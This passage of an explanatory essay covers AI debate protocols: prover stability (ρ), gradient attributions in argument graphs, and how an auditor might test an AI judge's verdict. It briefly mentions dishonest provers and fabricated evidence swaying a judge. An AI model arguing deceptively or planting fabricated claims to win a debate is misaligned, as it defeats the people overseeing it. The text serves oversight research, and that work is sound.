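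This creates a difficulty for honest provers, because the estimator can also spread small doubts over a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover success only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the following holds:

if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε.

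The definition limits only each subclaim's own probability of error, so the errors don't have to be independent. It replaces an earlier definition, based on conditional probabilities, that led to a mistake in the main theorem.

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a conclusion needs support from a majority of scientific studies, and two thirds support it. In that case ρ is 4, however many studies there are. With d levels of subclaims, the honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For three levels, this bound is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10.

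The protocol needs stability only so that an honest prover can win. An honest estimator can still avoid losing to a dishonest prover when the argument is unstable, so the protocol rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones. A prover's defeat in an unstable debate therefore doesn't prove that the claim was false.

### What gradients reveal about stability

Gradient attributions can expose some unstable arguments. We can represent the claim that the number is prime as a topic with a base score of 1, and add ten attackers, one for the possibility of a factor in each range. If attacker i has a base score of pᵢ, DF-QuAD gives the topic a strength of

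(1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − p₁₀).

When every pᵢ is 0, the topic has a strength of 1 and every removal attribution is 0. But every gradient is −1, and their absolute values add up to 10. Raising all ten pᵢ to 0.01 lowers the topic's strength to 0.904, and raising them to 0.1 lowers it to 0.349. Ranking the gradients would not single out any claim, because they are equal, but their sum shows that many small errors could together overturn the conclusion.

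Gradients can also miss instability. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the verdict follows the majority. Reversing any one study leaves at least seven in favour, so no study can change the verdict alone. Suppose also that the verdict's score is the probability of a majority and that the studies' errors are independent. Then all the gradients are 0 when we are certain of every result. But if two of the favourable studies are wrong, only six remain in favour and the majority is lost. If those two are chosen at random, each favourable study has only a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, but the verdict is certain to change, which is why ρ is 4.

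When every subclaim is certain, the sizes of the gradients add up to the number of subclaims that could each overturn the conclusion alone. The value of ρ is at least this number and can be larger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, which also counts groups of subclaims that overturn the conclusion together. A large sum therefore proves that an argument is unstable, but an argument with a small sum can be unstable too.

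The formula for the ten ranges also treats the doubts as independent. With a doubt of 0.1 about each range, it gives the topic a strength of 0.349. But suppose exactly one range contains a factor, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Each doubt is still 0.1, yet the number is certainly not prime. Separate base scores can't distinguish these two cases, so no attribution computed from them can show which one applies. An auditor has to ask whether the subclaims could fail together, or whether one of them is bound to fail.

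### What an auditor could do now

An auditor of a debate with twenty claims can't test every combination on the judge, but can use the graph to choose which ones to try. A reasonable set would be the original transcript, one control edit, the three claims with the largest removal attributions, two groups of claims that might be redundant, and three low-ranked claims chosen at random. Without the random claims, the auditor would miss any influential claim that the graph ranks low. At 30 runs per version, this takes 300 runs of the judge, enough to detect large shifts but not small ones.

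If the results contradict the graph, the auditor should rely on the results for this judge and use the graph only to suggest further tests. Even if the two agree, the auditor still has to check the influential claims against outside evidence, because a fabricated inspection report can move a judge as much as a genuine one. For the bridge, that means opening the original report and perhaps sending someone to look at the crack.

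An attribution covers only the arguments the debaters made. If neither debater mentioned that the inspection skipped one of the piers, that objection has no base score, arrows or attribution. To find missing objections, the auditor can ask engineers or another AI system to read the transcript and list them, then add each one to the transcript and rerun the judge. This shows how much each listed objection would have changed the verdict, but it can't account for objections that nobody thought of.
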